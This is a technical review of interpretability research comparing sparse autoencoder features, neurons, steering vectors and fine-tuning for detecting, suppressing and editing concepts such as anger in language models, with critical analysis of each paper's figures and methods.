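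Features score higher than coordinates in every column. In Gemma the gap is smallest for emotions, the labels closest to "anger". Increasing dictionary size and increasing sparsity both raise scores, by similar amounts. The 65k dictionary with 197 active features scores higher than the 16k one with 116 on two datasets and lower on three, so quadrupling the size roughly made up for the lower sparsity. Some of the improvement could come from the rule about single-concept units, because a rarely active feature has fewer chances to fire on a second concept. Fereidouni and colleagues don't report how many units scored 1 under that rule.

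A simpler count supports the same conclusion. It compares the 80 units with the highest average activation for each concept and measures how many the concepts share. For parts of speech, the overlap across all four classes was about 38% for Gemma's coordinates and 18% for the 16k dictionary, so nearly a fifth of the dictionary's strongest features still weren't specific to one part of speech.

### What suppressing a concept cost

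Fereidouni and colleagues then tried to make the model fail at recognising one concept while still recognising the others. They tested five ways of suppressing activations:

- **Full masking** sets the units most active for the concept to zero.
- **Range masking** does so only when the activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average for the concept.
- **Adaptive dampening** reduces the activation by an amount that depends on its distance from that average.
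- **AURA**, an earlier method, weakens each unit according to how well it distinguishes the concept from the rest.
- **APP**, their own method, reduces an activation in proportion to the probability that the concept caused it.

Suppose an activation of 6 is three times as common in angry texts as in calm ones, and the two kinds of text are equally likely beforehand. The probability that a text with this activation is angry is then 0.75, so APP multiplies the activation by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, reducing it to 1.5. APP would hardly change an activation typical of calm texts.

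One measure was the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. The other was the same difference for confidence, the probability the model gave its answer. Four Gemma dictionaries, five datasets and these two measures gave 40 comparisons between features and coordinates for each method. Features were more selective in all 40 with AURA, 38 with APP, 29 with adaptive dampening, 22 with range masking and 19 with full masking. Features therefore allowed more selective suppression mainly when the method took into account how the other concepts activate them. On the part-of-speech task, fully masking features cut accuracy equally for all four classes, so it damaged the whole task instead of removing one concept.

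They also measured the increase in perplexity, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the words that actually come next. With full masking, perplexity rose by 11 to 24 for Gemma's coordinates and by 2 to 16 for its features. APP was far gentler. Its results for two datasets, with the sparser 65k dictionary for Gemma, were:

| Units edited with APP | Emotions: target / others | Perplexity | News: target / others | Perplexity |
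|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma coordinates | −6.6 / −1.5 | +0.15 | −35.6 / −0.8 | +0.39 |
| Gemma features | −26.8 / −3.6 | +0.08 | −62.4 / −2.2 | +0.23 |
| DeepSeek coordinates | −10.6 / −0.7 | +0.03 | −19.3 / −0.9 | +0.18 |
| DeepSeek features | −9.8 / −0.6 | +1.32 | −50.7 / −2.0 | +4.24 |

The accuracy changes are in percentage points. In Gemma, features look better on every measure that matters here: editing them has a much larger effect on the target and does less damage to the model's general predictions. DeepSeek shows the same trends only for selectivity, although Fereidouni and colleagues make the claim without that limit. For emotions, the trend does not hold even for accuracy. Editing DeepSeek's features raised perplexity more than editing its coordinates did, with every method and on every dataset. With APP, the increase was 11 to 79 times as large.

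Across both models, units with a higher separability score also allowed more selective suppression. The correlation was 0.77 for the average of the four partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. These figures pool features with coordinates, so part of the correlation may only reflect that features do better on both measures. The team made the edits right before the model scores its output, and only at the token that gives the label, so no later layers could react and the result gives little evidence about longer text. They also excluded SAE features that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's examples, so the features with the lowest recall were not tested.

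### How splitting and absorption leave gaps

Feature splitting lowers recall even when the individual features work properly. Say anger has split into four features, for angry emails, dialogue, reviews and news quotes, and each fires on a different 120 of the 500 angry sentences, giving it a recall of 24%. A rater who sees examples from the email feature may well call it "anger", but an edit to that feature would leave the other three unchanged. Counting the concept as present when any of the four is active raises recall to 96%. Requiring all four to be active, as in the combinations that Zhang and colleagues test, would lower recall further.

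Absorption leaves a general feature in place but with holes in it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, describe it, following earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, with a "math" feature that fails to fire when a more specific "algebra" feature does. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let m be the direction for mathematics and a, at right angles to it, the direction for whatever is special about algebra, both of length 1. An algebra text is then m + a. The SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

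- with a feature for m and a feature for a, both at 1, for a total activation of 2
- with one feature that points along m + a, at √2, for a total of 1.41

Suppose m and a are orthogonal unit directions for mathematics and algebra, and algebra text activates both. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct m + a equally well with two features or with a single algebra feature, and training favours the single feature because it is sparser. The mathematics feature can easily fail to fire on algebra. If it reads activations through m − a, its activation is 1 for other mathematics and 0 for algebra. Its examples will all be mathematical and its description will be "mathematics", even though it misses an entire branch of the subject. Good average recall can hide these misses because they are all in that one branch.

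Zhang and colleagues looked for such gaps in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using nearly 169,000 tokens labelled by their first letter. First letters are a convenient test because nobody disputes which tokens begin with "s", and every token that begins with "st" is one of them. For each letter they picked the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. Only 5% of these features came close to matching the letter. Most were too broad. The "b" feature also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and many seemed to represent something like "this letter near the start". A rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

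In one small dictionary, the "s" feature missed 682 tokens that begin with "s". A feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of them instead, a pattern called absorption. But the "st" feature also fired on "estanding", which begins with "e". Nearly all the absorbing features in the study were similar, and about half the tokens they fired on didn't begin with the relevant letter. Many represented a word or stem, often with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can be an overlap between the model's own concepts, whereas in the usual account a feature for a narrow concept fires in place of the feature for the broader concept that contains it. Repairing the "s" feature would require adding dozens of these absorbing features, which would also bring in many tokens that don't begin with "s".

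### Whether a feature fires on new text of the same kind

The first-letter test needs a concept with known members. Tian and colleagues wanted a test of recall that works for any feature, including those for which nobody has labels. They call it sensitivity and measure it in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short snippets that activate the feature, ten of them the strongest.
2. Show the snippets to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
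3. Run the model on the new texts.
4. Calculate the share that activate the feature.

They gave GPT-4.1-mini no written description of the feature, because with one, a failure could mean either that the feature missed a relevant text or that the description was too broad. In early trials, adding descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature.

The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for the residual stream in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 is only 6% of the features tested. The true share may well be higher, because they had to discard almost four fifths of the 10,000 features they sampled. Some features were too rare and others stopped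 firing when their examples were shortened, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that discarding these favours common and simple features.

A low score would mean little if GPT-4.1-mini had written irrelevant texts. To check this, annotators, including at least one author, compared new texts with a feature's examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature and 83% of real activating texts "indistinguishable" from the examples. Only one of the 62 generated texts seemed unrelated. The sample is small, but it supports the view that the features missed relevant text.

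Sensitivity measures how reliably a feature fires on new texts that match the pattern in its own examples, not how well it detects a concept that people chose beforehand. A feature for angry emails can have perfect sensitivity while missing every other kind of anger, so splitting a concept into narrower features need not lower the score. Absorption lowers it only if the new texts include cases where the feature fails to fire because a more specific feature fires instead. The new texts are all meant to fit the pattern, so the score doesn't drop if the feature also fires on unrelated texts such as tax forms.

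Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million. It also fell as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, across seven types of SAE. With the size fixed, sensitivity rose when more features were active at once. Fereidouni and colleagues found the opposite for separability, which was best in large dictionaries with few active features. The studies used different layers and tests, but the results probably differ because precision trades off against recall. When a dictionary has more features and each fires more rarely, there are fewer unrelated activations but more missed instances. Zhang and colleagues' first-letter results fit this explanation. As more features became active, overlap replaced absorption. The broad feature fired on 41% of the narrow feature's tokens when few features were active and 99% when many were, but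 by then features were mixing concepts again. So we shouldn't expect any one SAE setting to give features that fire on the whole of a concept and on nothing else.

### Training features on labelled concepts

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) added concept labels to an SAE's training and measured the effect. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and old model, on biographies of 1,000 invented people and asked it about six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city.

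To see how many features share a relation, they took each feature's average activation on questions about it, divided by the total so that the shares bₖ sum to 1, and calculated

effective number of features = exp(−Σ bₖ ln bₖ)

The measure is 4 when four features have equal shares, and 1.2 when one has 97% and the other three have 1% each. For an ordinary SAE, it ranged from hundreds to thousands per relation, depending on the layer. With labels, it was about 1.

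The first figure probably exaggerates how badly ordinary SAEs scatter a concept. The formula counts every feature that is active on a birth-date question, including any that respond to the person's name or to questions in general. It is also unclear how sparse the ordinary SAE was. The paper's main text says that its training included a sparsity penalty, while an appendix says that only reconstruction counted in that phase. Without the penalty, thousands of active features would be no surprise. (The formula as printed covers only the six features reserved for the relations, which would cap the result at 6, so Yang and colleagues must have applied it to the whole dictionary.)

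AlignSAE starts from this ordinary SAE and reserves one feature for each of the six relations. Further training adds three terms to the loss. The first rewards the SAE when the right reserved feature is the most active of the six, the second penalises correlation between the reserved features and the roughly 10,000 free ones, and the third trains the reserved features to help predict the answer. In layer 6, the right feature was the most active of the six on all test questions with familiar wording. On questions with new wording, such as "alma mater" where training had used "go to college", it was the most active 91% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

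This is good separation, but only among six relations. Every question concerned one of them, so the test can't show whether the birth-date feature stays inactive in ordinary text unrelated to birth dates. A second task used 20 relations, again with templated questions. Relations like these also have clear boundaries, whereas anger would be harder to label because people would first have to agree on which sentences count.

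Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reserved features control the answer. Adding the university feature's direction to the residual stream during a question about someone's birth date made the model answer "Wesleyan University". In layer 6, such swaps produced the correct new answer 85% of the time at the best strength, according to the results table, though the abstract gives 94.8%. When they trained without the penalty on correlation, the right feature was still the most active on 69% of newly worded questions, but swaps worked only 5% of the time. Without the answer-prediction term, the right feature was the most active no more often than chance, yet 72% of swaps succeeded at a very high strength. A feature's activations may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works for editing a concept.

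## Finding the neurons or feature for a concept and making the edit

Han and colleagues selected both neurons and features for editing based on their influence on a single concept word, such as "anger". They compared these edits with fine-tuning and with steering vectors, which don't require a search for neurons or features.

### Neurons: scoring, filtering and rescaling

The method for neurons comes from earlier work on editing facts. It starts with a prompt that describes a situation and ends in "You feel", together with a target word, here "anger". Take a neuron whose activation on that prompt is w, and let P(x) be the probability of "anger" when the researcher sets the neuron to x. The neuron's attribution score is

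Attr(neuron) = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

P′ is the slope of P, so the integral is the average slope as the activation rises from 0 to w. Han and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps. If only this neuron's activation changes, the score is P(w) − P(0), which is how much the probability of "anger" would fall if someone switched the neuron off. For example, if that probability is 3% normally and 1% with the neuron off, the score is 0.02.

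On each prompt, they dropped every neuron that scored less than a tenth of the maximum. They put the situations into several different templates, so that the choice wouldn't depend on one wording, and kept 400 to 500 neurons that passed the threshold on enough of the prompts. The edit multiplies the activation of each by the same factor:

w → βw

A β above 1 should strengthen the concept and a β below 1 should weaken it. However, the search scores each neuron by the effect of setting it alone to zero, while the edit to strengthen anger raises hundreds of neurons together.

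### Features: a shortlist and the "Reinforcer"

For a feature with activation c, the score is simpler:

Attr(feature) = c · ∂P/∂c

This uses the slope at the feature's actual activation instead of averaging along a path. Han and colleagues found that averaging hardly changed the results and cost much more. When the target is several tokens long, the last token of the prompt has very little influence on the probabilities of the later ones, so they use the loss over the whole target instead:

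Attr(feature) = −c · ∂Loss/∂c, where Loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ)

Here T is the number of target tokens and yₜ is the t-th target token. A feature that isn't active on the prompt has c = 0 and scores zero, so the search finds only features that the example prompts activate.

In 100 sampled sentences, the feature Han and colleagues wanted was among the ten highest-scoring ones 79.8% of the time, but they still had to work out which of the ten it was. They used a check they call the Reinforcer, which takes less compute than having a language model describe each feature from example texts. They set one feature to a very high value, such as 100, let the model generate text, and labelled the feature with the word the model repeated. For example, with its anger feature at 100, the model continued "You see a beautiful flower, then you feel" by writing "anger" over and over.

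The word repeats because the feature dominates the SAE's reconstruction. If its activation C is far larger than the rest,

h_rec ≈ C · W₂,ₖ

where W₂,ₖ is the direction of feature k. The residual stream then points almost the same way at every step, whatever the text, and the model keeps picking the token that this direction favours most.

To check the label, Han and colleagues took one such feature in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B and collected the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most. One was about Admetus angering the goddess Artemis, another about Cain killing Abel out of jealousy. GPT-4 suggested the name "Emotional Intensity" and mentioned anger and rage. Han and colleagues consider this consistent with "anger", although "Emotional Intensity" is a broader concept. The Reinforcer can't determine which label fits better, because it identifies only the word or words the feature promotes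 most.

For the edit itself, they set the chosen feature to a constant,

c → C

and put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original residual stream. The reconstruction is never perfect, so this also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture, a side effect that has nothing to do with anger.

### Steering vectors and fine-tuning

A steering vector needs examples with and without the concept. Han and colleagues record the residual stream for both, average the differences, and add the result while the model writes:

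v = (1/N) Σ (h_pos − h_neg)

h → h + kv

Suppose the stream had two coordinates and averaged (2, 1) on angry sentences and (0, 1) on the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives v = (2, 0), so the coordinate with the same average in both sets cancels out. Any other consistent difference between the sets, such as sentence length, would also end up in v.

Their fine-tuning retrains only the W_down matrix of one layer, on 1,200 example sentences per emotion. They used GPT-4 to reach that number.

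### What the edits do to a silent unit

These edits differ in more than the units they change. Multiplying zero by β gives zero, so rescaling leaves a silent neuron silent. Setting a feature to C switches it on whatever the prompt. With invented numbers:

| Prompt | Neuron, β = 3 | Feature, C = 40 | Steering vector, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An argument | 4 → 12 | 15 → 40 | adds 2v |
| A favourite breakfast | 0 → 0 | 0 → 40 | adds 2v |

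Activations in models like Llama 3 are rarely exactly zero, so rescaling them usually has some effect. But tripling an activation of 0.1 only raises it to 0.3, and tripling −0.1 gives −0.3, which pushes the output away from anger if positive activation promotes it.

Most of the examples Han and colleagues print are of this second type, where the prompt gives the model little reason to be angry. In one, the narrator discovers an old family photo album. With the neurons rescaled, Llama still wrote about excitement and curiosity. With the anger feature set to C, the narrator was angry that their parents had never shown them the album. A neuron that contributes to "anger" in a quarrel may barely activate here, so rescaling it may change little. Han and colleagues didn't try setting the neurons to a constant, which would have shown how much of the difference comes from the neurons and how much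 from rescaling them.

### How often the edits worked

Han and colleagues tested how often an edit has the intended effect, which they call editing reliability, for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. They took 200 sentences per emotion from an existing dataset and had GPT-4 write another 200. They used a quarter of the data to find the units or compute the vector, a quarter to tune the edit strength, and half for the test. While tuning, they looked for strong emotional effects and screened for repeated words and high perplexity.

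GPT-4 then scored the emotional intensity of the text before and after each edit. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders because it tends to favour a text based on its position. An edit counted as successful if it raised the score. The researchers also reviewed 80 outputs from each of ten sets of results by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 91.75% of them.

| Model and layer | Neuron editing | SAE feature | Steering vector | Fine-tuning |
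|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 46.56% | 73.48% | 61.73% | 36.19% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 34.48% | 97.54% | 82.76% | 25.62% |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | 37.93% | – | 100% | 38.91% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 48.28% | 95.57% | 47.29% | 26.60% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 45.32% | – | 98.52% | 26.11% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | 45.81% | – | 100% | 33.50% |

These are averages over the six emotions. In the three settings with an SAE result, SAE features beat every other method, and beat neuron editing by at least 27 points. Results vary by emotion. At layer 30 of Llama, the SAE edit worked for 76% of the anger cases and the steering vector for 47%, but for happiness the steering vector did better, 84% to 65%.

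In the other three settings, the search found too few features to test. It found none for any emotion in Llama's layer 5, and only one for sadness in each of Gemma's layers 5 and 15. Steering vectors reached 98.5 to 100% in those settings. So if you're free to choose the layer, steering vectors do at least as well as features on this test, and the claim that SAEs are the most reliable method holds only for the layers where the search succeeds.

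Han and colleagues attribute the missing features to concepts not having fully formed in early layers. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a steering vector computed from layer 5 produced the right emotion every time. The SAE may lack a feature for the emotion, or the Reinforcer may fail to reveal it because many later layers lie between an early feature and the output.

The neuron-editing scores of 34% to 48% are also hard to interpret without a control, because GPT-4 would rate the new version higher in up to half of cases even if the edit changed the text at random, depending on how often it gave ties. Han and colleagues don't report a test that edits 450 random neurons, which would show whether the chosen ones affect the emotion at all. Fine-tuning scores even lower, which they attribute partly to their small, simple dataset.

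A high success rate doesn't distinguish a concept from a text pattern either. GPT-4 could give a higher anger score because the text is angry throughout or because it contains the word "anger". Han and colleagues use a separate measurement of word probabilities to make that distinction.

### Whether different edits use the same neurons

SAE edits and steering vectors act on the residual stream and don't touch neurons directly. To compare them with neuron editing anyway, Han and colleagues calculated how the neurons would have had to change to produce the same result:

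Δn_SAE = W⁺(h_rec − h) / n

Δn_SV = W⁺v / n

W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_down, and the division is entry by entry, so Δn is each neuron's change relative to its own activation. They took the neurons with the largest values in Δn, using the same number as in neuron editing. For fine-tuning, they took the neurons whose columns in W_down had changed most relative to the columns' length.

In Llama's layer 30, the SAE and steering-vector sets shared 66.39% of their neurons. The neuron-editing set shared 0.40% with the SAE set and 6.09% with the fine-tuning set. Han and colleagues see this as support for dividing the methods into those that alter the residual stream directly and those that alter the parameters.

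The 66% overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two formulas differ only in the edit they start from. Both divide by n, which favours neurons with activations near zero. A neuron at 0.01 that must change by 0.1 gets a value of 10, while a neuron at 5 that must change by 2 gets only 0.4. Both lists therefore draw heavily on the same near-zero neurons, whatever the edits are. A rough calculation suggests that the shared division alone would produce an overlap of nearly 30% if the two sets of changes before the division were unrelated and normally distributed. The overlap beyond that suggests that the SAE feature and the steering vector push the stream in related directions, but comparing W₂,ₖ with v would have been a simpler test.

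The very low overlap with neuron editing has a similar explanation. A layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, so two random sets of 450 would share about 3%, well above the observed 0.40%. Neuron editing multiplies by the activation when it scores a neuron, which favours active neurons, while the back-calculation divides by it, which favours silent ones. The two methods would therefore tend to pick different neurons even if they were editing the same concept.

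The back-calculation also has no unique answer, because with 14,336 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, infinitely many combinations of neuron changes would produce the same edit. The pseudo-inverse picks the combination with the smallest total size, which may not resemble the neuron activity when the model expresses anger.

### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

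A feature's activations don't determine its effect on the output, so *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores each feature separately for its relation to the input and its effect on the output.

Both scores start from a list of 20 tokens. To get it, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, a technique called the logit lens. The list shows which tokens the feature would favour if no later layer changed anything. The input score compares it with the tokens that activate the feature most strongly in real text:

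S_in = share of the top-activating tokens that are on the list

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and push the feature up by ten times the strongest activation of any feature at that point. They then take the highest-ranked token from the list, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) · p

S_out = P(with the push) − P(without it)

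The rank hardly affects S_out in practice. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so even a token at rank 100 loses only 0.04% of its score, and S_out is close to the plain increase in probability.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B shows why the scores can differ. It activates on forms of the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. At high strength, the model wrote "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Someone using the Reinforcer would have labelled this feature "school", even though it detects "primary". A layer-22 feature, by contrast, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At moderate strength, it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength, it repeated "hair".

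Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. This may explain some of Han and colleagues' missing features, because layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B is in the first half, where features have almost no direct effect on the output, and layer 15 is in the middle region. Han and colleagues' Reinforcer works much like the output score, since both strongly amplify a feature and measure which tokens appear. It would tend to reject an early-layer feature even if that feature detects emotion well.

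To test whether the output score helps, Arad and colleagues had the model continue 50 short openings by up to 20 tokens while steering with each feature. They counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Filtering by output score also raised the average for late-layer features from about 0.8 to the same 1.1 to 1.4, so the score does more than pick out late layers.

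This test is partly circular, because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens. A test on AxBench, a steering benchmark, is more independent. A language model rates whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction, and the combined score ranges from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average combined score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31.

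Those are improvements of 86% and 21%. The two- to threefold gain in the paper's abstract comes from comparing with the benchmark's originally published SAE scores, which were lower than Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores. The benchmark also pairs each concept with a particular feature, so removing a feature removes its concept from the average. The higher score therefore shows that the output score can be used to predict which edits will work, but not that an editor can find a good feature for any given concept.

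The few features that score high on both measures can be awkward to steer with. For example, steering with a feature for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses". Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tend to produce words that often occur next to their main word, instead of the word itself.

The "hair" feature is also a problem for Han and colleagues' claim. Its top five tokens are all forms of "hair", so a feature can get a high output score by promoting one word and its spellings. A feature could therefore rate as excellent for steering by this score and still capture only what Han and colleagues would call a text pattern.

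### Whether easily described SAEs steer better

If the features people can describe also steered well, an editor could choose features by their descriptions and skip these extra scores. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, published at ICLR 2026, tests a version of this idea by comparing whole SAEs. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on the residual streams of three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured each SAE's average interpretability score and its average steering score on AxBench's scale.

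They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of SAE pairs in which the SAE with the higher interpretability score steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse, with an adjustment for ties. Over all 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. τ was highest, at 0.54, among the SAEs with about 50 features active per token. It was −0.22 among those with about 520, but with only 15 SAEs in each group, that negative value could easily be chance.

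The researchers then looked for the features that steer best in each SAE, using a score they call Δ Token Confidence:

Cₖ = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ, over the k most probable next tokens

ΔCₖ = Cₖ(with the feature amplified) − Cₖ(without)

They used k = 1, so only the most probable token counts. If amplifying a feature raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, C falls from 1.61 to 0.51 and ΔC is −1.10. They ranked features by the absolute value of ΔC. The score does not identify which token changed or indicate whether that token is related to the feature's description.

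| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by Δ Token Confidence beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline figure, 52.52%, is the average difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features. Δ Token Confidence does worse than the output score in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. The researchers tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so some of the gain may be due to chance in that choice.

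For the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering nearly disappeared (0.08, p = 0.26). The October 2025 preprint had reported −0.069, but for a different quantity, the percentage by which selection improved each SAE. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so there is no good evidence that interpretability harms steering.

The study shows that interpretability scores are little help in choosing between SAEs for editing. It can't determine whether a clearly describable feature steers better than a vague one in the same SAE, because each data point is an average over many features.

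### Predicting an edit from activations or gradients

Many other methods also score features by their activations. For example, a researcher might use a correlation, a difference in averages or a simple regression called a linear probe to find features that are more active when the model gives a certain answer. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that no such score can, in general, determine what an edit to the feature will do.

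The proof works because ordinary prompts only show how the model responds to activations that ordinarily occur. An edit can push the residual stream in a direction in which ordinary activations never vary, and two models that behave identically on all ordinary activations could react to that push in opposite ways. The paper's simplest example has two numbers that are always equal. Suppose they are an anger feature and a shouting feature, and the output depends only on shouting. The anger feature then predicts the output perfectly, but raising it alone doesn't change the output.

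Guo and colleagues propose ranking features by a gradient estimate instead. If an edit changes the activations H by Δ(H), and F(H) is the model's output, here the log-probability of the answer, the estimated effect is

α = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

over the prompts. The gradient ∇F says how the output responds to a small push in each direction, and one backward pass per prompt is enough to compute it. Han and colleagues' feature score is close to a special case. Zeroing a feature changes its activation by −c, so the estimated change in the probability of "anger" is −c · ∂P/∂c, their score with the sign reversed.

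In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the feature that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability. Zeroing the feature it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter the size of the first. The gradient predicted both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so the overall figures matter more.

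Those come from GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with tasks such as recalling capitals and simple addition. When zeroing a feature had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe was right in 17 to 35%, worse than a coin toss. It reads only the last token of the prompt, and if the feature is inactive there, it predicts no change, which counts as wrong. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the features selected by activation had a non-negligible estimated effect, but the probe predicted almost none.

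The gradient was also better for choosing features. Guo and colleagues picked sets of up to ten features per task and zeroed them on new prompts. Sets chosen by gradient changed the answer more than those chosen by correlation or probe for every model and task. They also had a larger average effect than sets chosen by the more sophisticated activation-based method from the Turkish example in three of the four models.

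The impossibility result means that an editor has to try an edit, or at least compute a gradient, before relying on it. Activation-based methods can still work. A steering vector is a difference in average activations and contains no information about how the output will respond, yet in Han and colleagues' test it worked in up to 100% of cases.

Gradients describe small changes, so they are less reliable for estimating the effect of a large push. When the push was as large as the feature's maximum observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features, but when it was five times as large, the real effect differed from the estimate by more than half for most of them. The Reinforcer and Arad and colleagues' output score avoid this problem by applying a large push and observing the result. However, an edit meant for use is usually gentler, to keep the text readable,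 and needs testing at its own strength.

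## Testing whether an edit changes the concept's other words

An edit that strengthens the concept of anger should make "fury" and "resentment" more likely along with "anger". If only "anger" becomes more likely, the edit has changed only how readily the model uses that word. Han and colleagues call the spread to related words output generalisation, and their claim about features and neurons depends mainly on one test of it.

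### The test with "anger"

They chose four synonyms of "anger", four antonyms, four related words that often appear near it, and four unrelated words. They then took the same steps for neuron editing, the SAE feature and the steering vector:

1. Strengthen anger in the model.
2. Give the model a prompt and let it write 20 tokens.
3. At each step, record the probability of every word on the list, whether or not the model picks it.
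4. Average the probabilities over the 20 steps and over the words in each group.

The paper gives the results for one prompt, "Your morning starts with your favorite breakfast. You feel". The probabilities below are in millionths, so the unedited model gave "anger" a probability of slightly less than one in a million at each step.

| Group | Words | Unedited | Neuron editing | SAE feature | Steering vector |
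|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept word | anger | 0.912 | 6.65 | 1,010 | 8.37 |
| Synonyms | rage, irritation, fury, mad | 2.57 | 4.62 | 566 | 22.6 |
| Antonyms | calmness, joy, contentment, happy | 1,390 | 424 | 567 | 162 |
| Related | frustration, argument, resentment, yelling | 0.612 | 0.604 | 33.1 | 12.2 |
| Unrelated | banana, laptop, galaxy, violin | 2.45 | 0.914 | 0.914 | 1.07 |

Han and colleagues mark the results of all three edits as valid for "anger", which became more likely, and for its antonyms, which became less likely. They also mark the SAE feature and the steering vector as valid for synonyms and related words, but the neuron edit as invalid for both. This contrast is their main reason for saying that the SAE finds the concept while neuron editing finds only a pattern.

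The generated texts fit this reading. Without an edit, the model continued the breakfast prompt by writing about feeling good, being happy and being ready to start the day. With the neurons strengthened, it wrote about feeling great and being ready to take on the day, so the word "happy" was gone but the good mood remained. With the SAE feature strengthened, it wrote that the person at breakfast was frustrated at not getting enough sleep.

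### What the ratios show

Dividing each probability by its value in the unedited model makes the edits easier to compare. The last two rows are explained below.

| | Neuron editing | SAE feature | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anger" | 7.3 | 1,107 | 9.2 |
| Synonyms | 1.8 | 220 | 8.8 |
| Related words | 0.99 | 54 | 20 |
| Antonyms | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Unrelated words | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
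| Synonyms' share of the log gain | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| The same, relative to unrelated words | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The neuron edit nearly doubled the probability of the synonyms, yet Han and colleagues mark this as a failure and describe it as no increase. They don't say how large a rise would have counted. They also say the edits had little impact on unrelated words, although all three cut the probability of those words by more than half.

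That fall matters because it affects how to read the other rows. At any one step, a word's log probability is its logit z minus a term that is the same for every word:

log p(word) = z(word) − log Z

Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. If an edit raises the logit of a common word, Z rises and other words become less likely, even if their own logits haven't changed. Comparing a word's log-probability with those of unrelated words removes this shared effect, because log Z cancels. Relative to unrelated words, the neuron edit raised the probability of synonyms 4.8-fold and related words 2.6-fold, so it no longer appears to have affected only "anger".

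The correction is open to doubt because the figure for unrelated words is the same to three digits, 0.914 millionths, for neuron editing and the SAE feature. This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. If the neuron figure is wrong, the 4.8 and the 2.6 are also wrong.

Comparison with unrelated words also changes the result for antonyms. The SAE edit reduced the antonyms (calm and happy words) to 0.41 of their earlier level, but it reduced unrelated words to 0.37. The edit therefore shows no particular effect on antonyms, even though it was marked as a pass. The steering vector does show one, since it reduced antonyms to 0.12 and unrelated words to only 0.44.

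A bigger problem is that the edits differed greatly in strength. Han and colleagues tuned each method separately to produce strong emotion in readable text, and didn't try to make each raise "anger" by the same amount. The SAE feature raised "anger" 1,107-fold and the neurons 7-fold, so we should expect the SAE feature to have raised the synonyms more too.

Using logarithms partly corrects for this. Suppose an edit adds 2 to the logit of "anger" and 1 to that of "fury". Ignoring the change in Z, it multiplies their probabilities by 7.4 and 2.7. At twice the strength, it multiplies them by 55 and 7.4. The log gain of "fury" is half that of "anger" at both strengths. This ratio stays exactly the same only if the logits change in proportion to the strength, which later layers of the model may prevent.

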